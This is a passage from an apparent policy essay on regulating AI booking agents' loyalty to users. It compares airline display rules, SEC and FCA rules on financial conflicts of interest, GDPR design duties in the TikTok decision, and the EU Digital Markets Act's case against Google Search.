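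Even a perfect ranking rule protects travellers less than a duty of loyalty would. A neutral list sorted by price may put a flight with a riskily short connection first, and the booking system has no duty to warn travellers about it. Neutral ranking protects competing airlines at least as much as travellers, which helps explain why those airlines campaigned for it.

### A best-interest rule for brokers

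Booking software can compare flights on the same route by price and time on the day of booking. Regulators of financial advice could not simply prescribe a ranking of investments, because an investment's most important feature is its future return, which nobody knows.

Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, requires brokers who recommend an investment to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put their own interests first. The SEC chose not to make brokers full fiduciaries, and the rule gives customers no new right to sue.

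Like the two-layer privacy statute that Richards and colleagues proposed, the regulation combines a broad standard with narrower requirements. A firm must have written procedures to identify its conflicts and at least disclose them. It must reduce incentives that might lead individual brokers to favour themselves or the firm. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular investments within a limited period. An inspector can check for a sales contest as easily as for a loose part on a toy. The regulation still allows ordinary commissions.

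### Schwab's cash

Investment advisers, unlike brokers, owe clients a fiduciary duty under federal law. The SEC's 2022 case against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries shows how that duty works when software gives the advice. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios was a robo-adviser, a service that invests clients' money automatically based on their answers to a questionnaire. Schwab advertised it as free of advisory and hidden fees, but Schwab kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash and placed that cash with its own bank, which lent it at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

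Suppose a client invested $50,000 and the service held 12% of it, or $6,000, in cash. If the bank earned two percentage points more on that money than it paid the client, Schwab would make $120 a year, equivalent to an annual fee of 0.24% on the whole portfolio. The client would also miss out on whatever the $6,000 could have earned in shares or bonds.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. The SEC found that Schwab's own analyses showed the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk under most market conditions. The misleading statements ran from March 2015 to November 2018. In June 2022, without admitting or denying the findings, the subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million for the affected clients, made up of a $135 million penalty and $52 million in surrendered profits and interest.

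The case was based on what Schwab had told its clients. The settlement required an independent consultant to review the service's disclosures and marketing, but did not forbid Schwab from holding clients' cash at its own bank. Schwab's fiduciary status had not prevented the conflict of interest, and the remedy came more than three years after the misleading statements ended. As with Practice Fusion, the most damaging evidence was in the company's own files. An outside tester could have seen that the portfolios held a lot of cash, but could not easily have shown that Schwab knew this was bad for clients.

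### The SEC's attempt to neutralise conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC's commissioners voted three to two to propose a rule meant to address such conflicts before they did harm. It covered brokers' and advisers' use of "predictive data analytics". Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) summarises the aim as stopping firms from using such technology to influence investors' behaviour for the firm's benefit and to the investors' detriment.

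The proposal relied on three definitions:

- A "covered technology" was any algorithm, model, correlation matrix or similar method that predicted, guided or directed investment-related behaviour or outcomes.
- An "investor interaction" included giving investors information, soliciting them, and making decisions for their accounts.
- A "conflict of interest" existed whenever a covered technology took the interests of the firm or its staff into consideration.

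A firm would have had to evaluate and test each technology it used with investors and decide whether any conflict put the firm's interests ahead of theirs. If one did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. Schwab, for instance, could have removed the bank's income from the factors that determined how much cash clients held. Under a similar rule, a hotel agent's provider could keep its commission if it made sure that the agent ignored the commission, which the paired test measures.

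The third definition caused much of the trouble. Airline regulators had barred rankings from using one fact, the airline's identity. The SEC's definition covered any interest of the firm, and a firm has an interest in nearly everything it does with customers. Critics also complained that the first definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Firms also asked why disclosure should be enough for the SEC when a human broker had a conflict but not when software did.

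A reasonable answer to that last objection is that software can repeat a small bias across millions of customers and tailor it to each one, and a notice does little to protect customers from steering they cannot see. The complaint about breadth is more serious. A firm using a complex model might be unable to tell whether the model had learned to serve the firm's interests, and the proposal would have required the firm to find out or stop using it.

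The SEC never adopted the rule. It withdrew the proposal in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), a notice dated June 12, and said that any future action would start with a new proposal.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK has imposed a broad duty on financial firms, but it concentrates on results. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023 for products on sale and extended it a year later to products that firms no longer sold. Its central principle is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, value for money, customers' understanding and support.

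Firms must monitor their customers' outcomes, and their boards must review the evidence at least once a year. This resembles the post-market monitoring of medical devices, except that each firm largely chooses its own measures. The Duty does not make a firm a fiduciary, and customers cannot sue for a breach.

The FCA soon applied it to a practice much like Schwab's. In 2023 the FCA surveyed 42 investment platforms and pension operators and found that 71% kept some of the interest on customers' cash. Of those, 61% also charged customers a fee for holding the cash. The firms earned £74.3 million from retained interest in June 2023 alone. That December the FCA told them to stop doing both and to show that any interest they kept was fair value, with changes in place by the end of February 2024.

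The FCA acted within months of the Duty taking effect, and it did not have to prove that any platform had misled anyone. But it left the conflict in place, since platforms could still keep interest if they could justify the amount. The episode involved one practice in one part of the industry, so it cannot show whether customers generally do better under the Duty. Before introducing the Duty, the FCA estimated that firms would spend about £0.7 billion to £2.4 billion preparing for it, but did not estimate the total benefits.

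### Feasibility or politics?

Regulators can specify neutral ranking, but the SEC's withdrawal is only weak evidence that they cannot specify a general duty to neutralise conflicts. The agency dropped 14 proposals on the same day under a new chair and explained that it was "getting back to [its] roots", according to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*. The others included rules on cybersecurity and on environmental and social disclosures, as Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler Era Rulemaking Agenda* notes, and the difficulty of defining loyalty does not explain why the agency dropped those.

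However, the proposal was in trouble before the politics changed. freewritings.law (2025) calls it "extremely controversial", and by mid-2024 the SEC planned, according to its agenda, to re-propose it rather than adopt it, even though the commissioners who had supported it were still in the majority. They evidently thought the text needed work, though they may also have feared losing in court.

Workable rules can lapse too, as the airline rules did. American regulators knew how to define biased ranking and expected it to return, but they still let the ban expire. The Consumer Duty was adopted even though it is broader than anything the SEC proposed. It had political support, because Parliament had required the FCA in 2021 to consult on a duty of care. It was also easier for firms to accept, because it let them keep their conflicts of interest as long as customers received good outcomes.

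Politics probably explains why the SEC's proposal failed when it did, but feasibility better explains the form of the rules that became law. Some target a specific practice, such as ranking by airline or holding a sales contest. Others allow the conflict of interest to remain, and regulators examine what customers receive. A ban on commissions for AI agents that book hotels would be a rule of the first kind, and a regulator could write it without defining every interest a provider might have.

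Such a ban would still need supporters. Congress took up airline displays after complaints from travel agents and from airlines that did not own a booking system, and Alaska Airlines had $15 million a year at stake. Schwab's clients had no comparable lobby, and neither does a traveller who overpays by $30. The traveller's most likely allies are hotels that AI agents have stopped recommending because they refuse to pay commission.

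## Does the GDPR turn a relational duty into a design requirement?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Unlike the rules on flight displays and financial advice, which each cover one industry, it covers almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, so it already applies to an AI agent that knows its user's name, budget and travel dates. Three of its rules resemble parts of a duty of loyalty, although it does not impose a general duty of the kind that some American privacy bills would create.

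The GDPR's fairness principle applies to all processing of personal data, though the GDPR never defines fairness. Purpose limitation requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 25 requires "data protection by design and by default", which means companies must build the GDPR's principles into their systems and, by default, process only the data needed for each purpose. According to Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had no exact equivalent of Article 25, and its similar provisions were mainly about security.

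Purpose limitation comes close to the American rule that an agent may use the principal's confidential information only for the principal's purposes. But under the GDPR the company chooses the purpose, and it may choose one that mainly benefits itself, such as advertising, as long as it has a legal basis and tells people in advance.

### Fairness in fourteen parts

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains what these rules mean for designers in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Under the guidelines, fairness rules out processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person concerned. The guidelines divide fairness into 14 design elements. The table shows six of them, with the evidence an inspector might use to check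 each.

| Element | What the EDPB expects | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | Neutral information and options, without manipulative language or design | The wording, size and position of buttons |
| Truthful | The company does what it has declared it will do with data | Actual data flows, compared with the privacy notice |
| Expectation | Data use matches what people reasonably expect | The declared purposes, and perhaps a survey of users |
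| Fair algorithms | The company regularly checks that algorithms serve their stated purposes, and corrects biases | The company's test records, and the inspector's own tests |
| Non-exploitation | The company does not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities | Judgement about who uses the service and how it treats them |
| Power balance | The company avoids imbalances of power, or compensates for them | No obvious measurement |

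The elements near the top of the table resemble a toy inspector's yes-or-no checks, while those near the bottom are almost as open-ended as loyalty itself. The EDPB says its lists are neither exhaustive nor binding, so a company can depart from an element if it complies with Article 25 in another way.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a search engine that makes money from targeted advertising wants its users to agree to more data collection. The company may ask, but it must present "yes" and "no" as equally visible choices, describe the consequences of each accurately, and make it easy to change the settings later. The company has a clear conflict of interest, because it earns more when users give up more data, and the guidelines regulate how it asks without removing that conflict.

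In another example, an online shop holds customers' names, addresses and purchase histories to deliver goods and take payment. The shop is considering software that would combine these records with public information to estimate each customer's purchasing power for advertising. Before using that feature, it must decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one and whether it has a legal basis. If not, it must not use the feature.

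The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that studied a user's past bookings to work out that the user would pay $180 for a room when $150 was available. If the user had supplied those bookings only to make reservations, the provider would have trouble justifying using them to increase its own commission.

But the GDPR has the same gap as the Data Care Act, because an agent can steer users without this kind of data. A regulator could argue that such an agent misleads people or that its algorithm does not serve its stated purpose. However, none of the 14 elements concerns who pays the company, and the GDPR does not require companies to hand over undisclosed profits to the people they misled.

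### TikTok's default settings

The Irish Data Protection Commission's decision against TikTok in September 2023 shows how regulators apply Article 25 to a real product. Ireland led the case because TikTok's European headquarters are in Dublin. The Commission examined how the app worked between July 31 and December 31, 2020. It looked at the default settings for users aged 13 to 17, how TikTok checked users' ages, what the app told children about its settings, and "Family Pairing", a feature that linked a child's account to an adult's.

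TikTok made children's accounts public by default, so anyone could see what the children posted, even without a TikTok account. The Commission found that this breached Article 25. It also found that TikTok had not checked whether the adult in Family Pairing was the child's parent or guardian, although that adult could switch on direct messages for users over 16. It fined TikTok €345 million and gave it three months to comply. TikTok challenged the decision in court.

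The Irish draft decision had not included a finding on fairness, but the Berlin authority objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute with a binding decision. The EDPB considered two pop-up windows. When children signed up, one window invited them to make the account private or to press "Skip", which left it public. When they posted a video, the other showed "Post Now" in bold, dark text beside a paler "Cancel". Children who wanted to keep the video private had to cancel and then find the privacy settings themselves. The EDPB concluded that both windows unfairly nudged children towards the public option.

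Regulators could make these findings by examining the screens, without requiring a parent or child to prove harm and without internal files like those that exposed Practice Fusion and Schwab.

The regulators had more difficulty with TikTok's age checks. Children under 13 were not allowed on the app, but could get in by entering a false date of birth. The EDPB seriously doubted that the checks were effective, but decided that it did not have enough information to find a breach. Article 25 requires measures that are appropriate in light of the "state of the art", among other factors, and the EDPB could not establish what age-checking technology had been available in 2020. Under the EDPB's own guidelines, companies must continuously reassess the state of the art. An inspector can record that an account is public, but can judge an age check only by comparing it with what other companies could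 have done at the time.

The decision also came late. TikTok had made accounts private by default for users under 16 in January 2021, eight months before the investigation opened. Article 25 applies once a company starts designing its system, but no regulator has to approve the system before launch. A company must assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance, but must consult the regulator only if it cannot reduce the risk.

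### Who has to comply

Article 25 binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, but not a company that only makes the software. Recital 78, part of the GDPR's non-binding introduction, states that makers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Toy safety law, by contrast, requires manufacturers to make their toys safe.

The GDPR relies on customers to put pressure on product makers. The EDPB advises controllers not to buy systems that prevent them from complying, because the controllers will be held responsible. It also advises them to switch off any functions of off-the-shelf software that lack a legal basis, and to ask suppliers to demonstrate how their products support compliance. That may work for a bank with a large budget, but a family-run travel agency has little influence over a major AI company.

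The gap is smaller when the provider of a consumer AI agent also runs the service, because that provider decides how to use people's data and is normally the controller. It is more serious when a travel agency builds a booking agent on another company's model. If the model learned in training to prefer large hotel chains, the agency would be responsible for any unfair use of its customers' data but might be unable to see how the preference arose. The model's developer might never handle that data, and would then have no duty to those customers under Article 25.

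#### Voluntary certificates

The GDPR does have a certification system, in Articles 42 and 43. An accredited body or a regulator can certify that a company's processing meets approved criteria, and the certificate lasts up to three years. Unlike the teddy bear's conformity assessment, certification is voluntary. It applies to a processing operation, such as handling loan applications, so software makers cannot simply have a product certified and sell it with a seal of compliance.

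A GDPR certificate also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because it creates no presumption of conformity. According to the EDPB, regulators must take the certificate into account, but only as one element in demonstrating compliance, and the company remains responsible for monitoring its own processing.

Companies have had little opportunity to use GDPR certification, and perhaps little reason to. Luxembourg's regulator adopted the first national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, in 2022. The EDPB approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, in October of that year, more than four years after the GDPR took effect. By 2025 regulators had approved only a handful of schemes, and certified companies were still rare. There are too few for a loyalty regulator to judge from the GDPR whether certified companies treat people better.

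### A best-interest duty for data intermediaries

The EU came closer to a duty of loyalty in the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The Act regulates data intermediaries, services that connect people or companies that have data with others that want to use it. An example would be an app that let runners offer their heart-rate data to medical researchers or insurers. The drafters feared that people would not share data through an intermediary that might itself exploit the data.

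The Act has three safeguards against this. An intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts work, but doesn't need to wait for approval. It must provide the service through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest when it helps them exercise their rights, particularly by explaining what the recipient intends to do with their data before they consent. The Act's introduction calls this a "fiduciary duty".

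The structural rules protect the best-interest duty much as Conaglen believes bans on conflicts protect a fiduciary's other work. If the runners' app also sold insurance, it would have a reason to recommend its own insurer's terms. An authority can check whether the app and the insurance business are separate companies without deciding whether a particular runner received good advice. The authority would have to judge the advice only under the best-interest duty, which covers a narrow task. Hotel-booking agents usually fall outside the Act because they arrange the sale of rooms, not access to data.

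Few companies have signed up. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a page by a web analytics company, reports 27 registered providers, compared with the 100 to 150 that officials expected, and attributes the shortfall to the burden of registration. That is plausible, but companies may also have stayed away because few people wanted to trade their data through an intermediary, whatever the rules.

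#### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Data Governance Act and moving its remaining rules into the Data Act. The proposal is part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. In its summary, the Commission lists voluntary trust-marks for data intermediaries among the main benefits for business.

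Intermediaries would no longer have to notify anyone. They could choose to register, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and only registered providers could use the label "data intermediation services provider recognised in the Union". The best-interest duty would still apply, but only as a condition of registration. An intermediary could avoid the duty by giving up the label, although the GDPR would still apply to its use of personal data. This resembles Zittrain's idea of voluntary fiduciary status, but the incentive here would be the right to use a label and logo.

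The version of the European Commission's proposal that the Council presidency circulated in June 2026 describes the current rules as too strict for providers "to find a sustainable financial model". It would therefore let intermediaries offer extra services, such as data analysis, from a functionally separate part of the same company instead of a separate legal entity. Micro and small companies would not need even this functional separation. A provider could not make the price of its basic service depend on whether customers bought the extras, and the very large platforms that EU law calls gatekeepers could not offer extras at all.

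Functional separation is harder to verify. An authority can find a separate company in a public register, but to confirm that two teams in one company work independently, it would have to examine who reports to whom, who can see the data and how the company sets bonuses. Lange's proposal to separate teams within AI companies has the same weakness.

Under the current Act, intermediaries can begin work as soon as they have submitted a notification. The June text is stricter in one respect, because an authority would check whether applicants met the conditions before registering them, and would normally have 12 weeks to decide. But the main penalty for a registered provider that kept breaking the rules would be the loss of its label and its place in the register, so it could continue in business as an unregistered intermediary.

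None of this is final. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on October 21, but final negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to agree on its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In June, two of the Parliament's committees proposed new rules on data intermediation in a joint draft report, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes the omnibus, arguing that it weakens protections in the name of simplification.

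If the proposal passes, the EU's nearest equivalent to a compulsory duty of loyalty will become an optional quality mark a few years after it was introduced. The stated reason involves the same trade-off between protection and revenue as the information-fiduciary debate.

### Engineering or paperwork?

TikTok's pop-ups are the best evidence that regulators can turn a relational value into a design requirement. A duty not to take advantage of a child's trust is as vague as anything in fiduciary law, but anyone with a phone can check whether a child's account is private by default and whether both buttons are equally prominent. The GDPR also gives regulators powers similar to those of product inspectors, including the power to order changes or ban the processing. The EDPB maintains that companies may not use an older system to process personal data if they cannot bring it into line with Article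 25.

The way companies may demonstrate compliance is evidence that fairness is reduced to paperwork. The EDPB insists that safeguards must actually work, but Article 25 prescribes no particular safeguard, and the guidelines let each company choose its own measures of success. One suggested measure is a fall in complaints. Someone who unknowingly paid $30 too much for a hotel room will not complain, so an agent that steered its users discreetly would score well. A company may instead explain why it considers its safeguards effective, without using such measures. Sociologists of law call it symbolic compliance when an organisation produces the documents a law requires without changing how it treats people.

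Both descriptions seem accurate for different parts of the GDPR. Fairness becomes a design requirement when unfair treatment is visible on screen, as it was in TikTok's case. When the treatment depends on a hidden calculation, regulators often begin with the company's own account of what its system does. AI agents that book rooms without showing alternatives will make this problem worse.

A loyalty regulator could still borrow protective defaults. It could require every booking agent to ignore commissions unless the user chose otherwise, and use paired tests to check whether the default worked. Few users would have a reason to change that setting, so the default would effectively ban steering by commission.

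## Does the Digital Markets Act achieve loyalty without a relationship?

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied since May 2023, sets rules for a few technology companies that many businesses and consumers can hardly avoid. Several of these rules prohibit things that fiduciaries are also forbidden to do, although the Act does not make the companies anyone's fiduciary. For example, a dominant search engine may not favor its own hotel service over rival services in its rankings.

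### How the Act works

The European Commission enforces the Act, first by designating a company as a "gatekeeper" for particular services, such as a search engine, a marketplace or an operating system. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller company after an investigation. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft.

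A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties and must be able to show that its measures work. Every year it publishes a compliance report and discusses it with rivals and customers at a public workshop. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach.

The Digital Markets Act's duties apply to gatekeepers because of their size, whether or not they undertook to look after their users' affairs. The fiduciary claim against the car dealers in *Hopcraft* depended on whether the dealers had given such an undertaking to their customers.

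### Duties that resemble loyalty

Article 6(5) bans gatekeepers from self-preferencing, which means ranking their own products above rivals' for reasons other than merit. It also requires them to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.

Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to obtain users' consent before combining their personal data from one service with data from another. The European Commission's staff document accompanying its review reports that more than 45% of some gatekeepers' users withhold consent, and that refusals reach 90% in some situations. Meta had offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between accepting the combination and paying for a subscription. In April 2025 the Commission found that this was not a genuine choice under the Act, and fined Meta €200 million. Since January 2026 Meta has also offered a version that uses less personal data and shows less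 personalised advertising. The Act goes further than the data protection guidelines on neutral buttons because it also governs which alternatives a company must offer.

Under Article 6(2), gatekeepers may not use their business customers' private data to compete with them. For example, a marketplace may not study a seller's unpublished sales figures to decide which products to copy. This is close to the fiduciary rule against profiting from a client's information. Outsiders can rarely see a breach. According to the staff document, one gatekeeper's lawyers conduct weekly checks of a random sample of internal requests for data.

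Article 6(3) covers defaults. Most people keep the browser or search engine that came with their phone, so choosing the default is a way of steering them. Gatekeepers must let users change defaults easily and uninstall most apps. In some cases, they must also show users a list of alternatives. Apple and Alphabet now show such lists in random order. After the Commission opened an investigation, Apple redesigned its browser list, and the Commission closed the case without finding a breach.

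A company could obey all these rules on paper and defeat them through contract terms, technical obstacles or confusing screens. Article 13 prohibits such circumvention by any means, including interface design. Like fiduciary law's open-ended duty, it can cover some tricks that legislators did not predict. The Commission could probably use it against a ranking formula like Apollo's, which looked neutral but favoured the airlines that owned the booking system. But Article 13 protects only the duties the Act lists, so it does not cover a new kind of disloyalty that breaches none of them.

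Article 15 requires each gatekeeper to give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers, and to publish an overview. These documents could reveal that a company estimates how much each user is willing to pay. However, the auditor checks only whether the description is accurate and does not assess whether the profiling is good for users. The Commission is considering whether companies need clearer guidance on what to describe.

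### Google Shopping and Google Search

Before the Act, the Commission had to use ordinary competition law against self-preferencing. It opened its Google Shopping case in November 2010, after rival price-comparison sites complained that Google demoted them and gave its own comparison service a prominent box. Several rounds of settlement talks failed, and in June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion. It used data from about 1.7 billion searches to establish, as the law required, that Google dominated the search market and that its conduct could harm competition. Google appealed twice and lost its final appeal in September 2024.

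Google has since told a tribunal that its remedy stopped the abuse, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. A Stockholm court disagreed and ordered Google to pay about £950 million to Klarna, which had bought a comparison site. PPC Land reports that judgment in *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade-press article mainly about the newer Digital Markets Act case.

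The Commission opened that case on March 25, 2024, less than three weeks after the duties began to bind Google, and sent preliminary findings a year later. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), dated July 23, found that Google Search favoured Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games, including a version of solitaire that appears when someone searches for it.

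According to PPC Land, the Commission applied a three-step test, which is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. A box of hotel offers counts as a distinct service because users can filter and compare the offers on commercial terms before booking. Favourable treatment includes pictures, filters and extra information as well as a higher position.

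Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rivals or users. The Commission answered that it did not need any. Not needing this evidence saves much work, as in the Minnesota case. The Commission also did not have to define a market or prove dominance.

The Commission took 28 months from opening the case to reaching a decision, compared with 79 months in Google Shopping. Google Shopping lasted fourteen years in full, but that includes two rounds of appeals, so the time to a decision is a fairer comparison. Enforcement under the Act was much faster, though the Commission still missed its own 12-month target.

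The duty to demonstrate compliance helped less than one might expect, because a company can still begin by asserting that it complies, and the regulator must then show why that is wrong. Google described its measures in its 2024 report, maintained in 2025 that they were sufficient, and reported no further changes in 2026. To reject that position, the Commission sent four formal requests for information, held ten meetings and wrote a 153-page decision.

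The fine was €460 million, about eleven hours of revenue for Google's parent. The legal maximum was about €35.6 billion, but the Commission set a low figure partly because this was one of the first cases under the Act. It based the fine on the gravity and duration of the breach, not on what Google had earned from it, whereas Cedar had to give up its whole €10 million. If Google continues to disobey, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. That is roughly €49 million a day on 2025 figures, so ten days of penalties could exceed the original fine.

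Google had 60 days to comply, until September 21, 2026 if counted from the date of the decision. It had already begun testing new displays for shopping, hotels and flights, which the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) called "substantial progress towards compliance". The document also covers a separate €430 million fine over Google's app store.

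### Whom the Act protects

According to the European Commission's review, "fairness" under the Act concerns an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users that lets a gatekeeper take a disproportionate advantage. The Act also aims at "contestability", meaning rivals can challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Users should benefit from both, but mostly through better competition. The table gives examples of how a user could still lose out.

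| Duty | Part of loyalty it resembles | How a user can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| No self-preferencing | No influence of self-interest on advice | A booking site sells prominence to all hotels on equal terms, and the user books the $180 room instead of the $150 one |
| Consent to combining data | Limits on data use | A single service works out from its own records that the user will accept a higher price |
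| No use of business customers' data to compete | No profit from a client's information | The platform leaves the hotels' private data alone but exploits what it knows about the guest |
| Free choice of defaults | Obedience to instructions | The user switches to a rival assistant that also steers by commission |
| Audited description of profiling | Candour | The company accurately describes a profile that it uses to sell the user a worse deal |

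Other laws, such as the GDPR, may cover some of these cases. But Article 6(5) fits the hotel example poorly, because the booking site owns neither hotel, so it is not favouring its own product. Google's shopping box shows the difference between fairness to sellers and loyalty to buyers in practice. Comparison services bid on behalf of shops for places in the box, once their advertisements pass checks on relevance and quality. Equal access to that auction is fairer to the comparison services, but it does not ensure that a shopper sees the cheapest offer.

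A gatekeeper can also satisfy a rule on equal treatment by making its service worse. The decision on Google Search lets Google choose between giving rivals the same prominence as its own services and removing that prominence. Google's hotel box has a map, filters and up to four offers, with prices where hotels supply them. Removing it would put Google on an equal footing with its rivals, but some travellers would lose a tool they liked. In its *DMA Review* questions and answers, the European Commission acknowledges that users may notice "less seamless integration" and expects the inconvenience to fade. A fiduciary could not defend giving a client worse service by saying that this helped the fiduciary's competitors.

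The most direct conflict concerns privacy. Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. The European Commission's measures require sharing to begin in January 2027 and allow AI chatbots that offer search to receive the data too (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google has appealed. It complains that it would have to hand over private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026) and that users would not know about the sharing or consent to it (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

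Google has a commercial reason to keep the data, and the Commission's order requires several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess the security risks of each recipient. Still, the Act starts from what rivals need to compete, while a duty of confidentiality of the kind Balkin proposed would start from what the person who typed the search had agreed to.

Sometimes the interests of businesses and users coincide. The Act stops gatekeepers from forbidding hotels to offer lower prices elsewhere, which gives travellers a chance of a cheaper room. It also requires gatekeepers to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside an app store. A loyal adviser would mention those offers itself, but the Act does not require the gatekeeper to do so.

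Users play little part in enforcement. Rivals have the money and motive to complain, and a coalition of 18 groups pressed the Commission to act against Google Search. Consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits under separate EU legislation, but the Commission says private enforcement of the Act is at an early stage.

### AI assistants

The Act's existing duties already apply to an AI service that is an integral part of a designated service, but the Commission has to designate a distinct AI service before they apply to it. The Commission can designate "virtual assistants", which the Act defines broadly enough to include software that takes a request and gives access to other services, such as a taxi app. None of the 23 services in the April 2026 review was a virtual assistant, but the Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

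Designation would also cover agents that display no list, which the proposed EU rules on ticket sales might miss. The Digital Markets Act defines ranking to include cases where a virtual assistant presents only one result. An assistant that showed no list but always booked its provider's own taxis could therefore break Article 6(5).

If Amazon offered its shopping agent in the EU as part of its marketplace, which the Commission has already designated under the Digital Markets Act, the agent could not favour Amazon's own batteries over similar ones from another seller. But the rule against self-preferencing would not stop it from favouring an outside seller that had bought advertising from Amazon. A seller that had not bought advertising might object that the ranking terms were unfair, but Amazon could answer that it sold advertising to everyone on the same terms.

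The Commission has not yet decided how the rules apply to Google's AI-written search answers, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Its July decision does not cover them, and it is still discussing them with Google. PPC Land argues that the decision's reasoning could extend to these answers because it treats a unit built mainly from licensed data as something other than search results. But a Frankfurt court has interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly in a case about AI Overviews.

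For now the Commission is focusing on rival assistants' access to Android phones. From July 2027, its July 2026 measures will let people start a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside apps, for example to book a taxi. Google has challenged this order as well, at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. If the order survives, people who distrust the dominant service will have an alternative, which Khan and Pozen thought a duty of loyalty could not provide, but the order does not make any of the assistants loyal.

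#### Should the Act cover more AI services?

Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted it to extend the duties to AI and cloud computing. The Commission decided to enforce the existing rules instead. The European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, urged it to reconsider because digital markets, and AI in particular, are changing quickly.

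*Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) presents the opposing view of a technology industry association, which wants regulators to rely on ordinary competition law. Classification is indeed difficult. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The designation requires risk assessments and independent audits for ChatGPT's search function but does not ban self-preferencing. ChatGPT also writes, advises and carries out tasks, so a regulator could reasonably call it an assistant too.

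Ordinary competition law would avoid that problem, but the delay would be a serious drawback. The decision in Google Shopping took almost seven years, and an AI agent may change several times in one year. A narrower solution would be to attach duties to a function, such as choosing what to buy for someone, as the FDA does with medical functions.

### What a loyalty regulator could take from the Act

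The most transferable part of the Digital Markets Act is its combination of a specific ban with a duty on the company to show that it complies. For hotel agents, the ban might be on letting the provider's earnings influence which room the agent books. The regulator would not need to prove that any traveller overpaid. A rule against circumvention would cover indirect payments such as advertising.

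The duty to demonstrate compliance would matter more for AI agents than it did for Google Search. Rival comparison sites could see their position on Google's results page, but a hotel cannot know that an agent considered it and booked another. Only the provider holds the contracts and can run the agent thousands of times with and without a commission. Google's compliance reports show that the regulator should specify this evidence in advance. It could require paired tests of a set size and accounts that match the payments, and treat a failure to produce them as a breach.

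The regulator would also have to change the duty so that it protects users instead of rivals. A provider should not be able to comply by removing useful features or by selling influence over its recommendations to every hotel on equal terms.

This kind of supervision probably works only for a small number of companies. The Commission calls constant dialogue with gatekeepers its main method of enforcement, and it needed ten meetings with Google over one article of the Act. It could not do the same for thousands of small firms that build booking agents. Supervising only the largest providers would cover most users if a few assistants dominate the market. But small firms can be disloyal too, and a consultancy like Cedar would have been far too small to be a gatekeeper.

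## Do AI laws and bills make loyalty a condition of market access?

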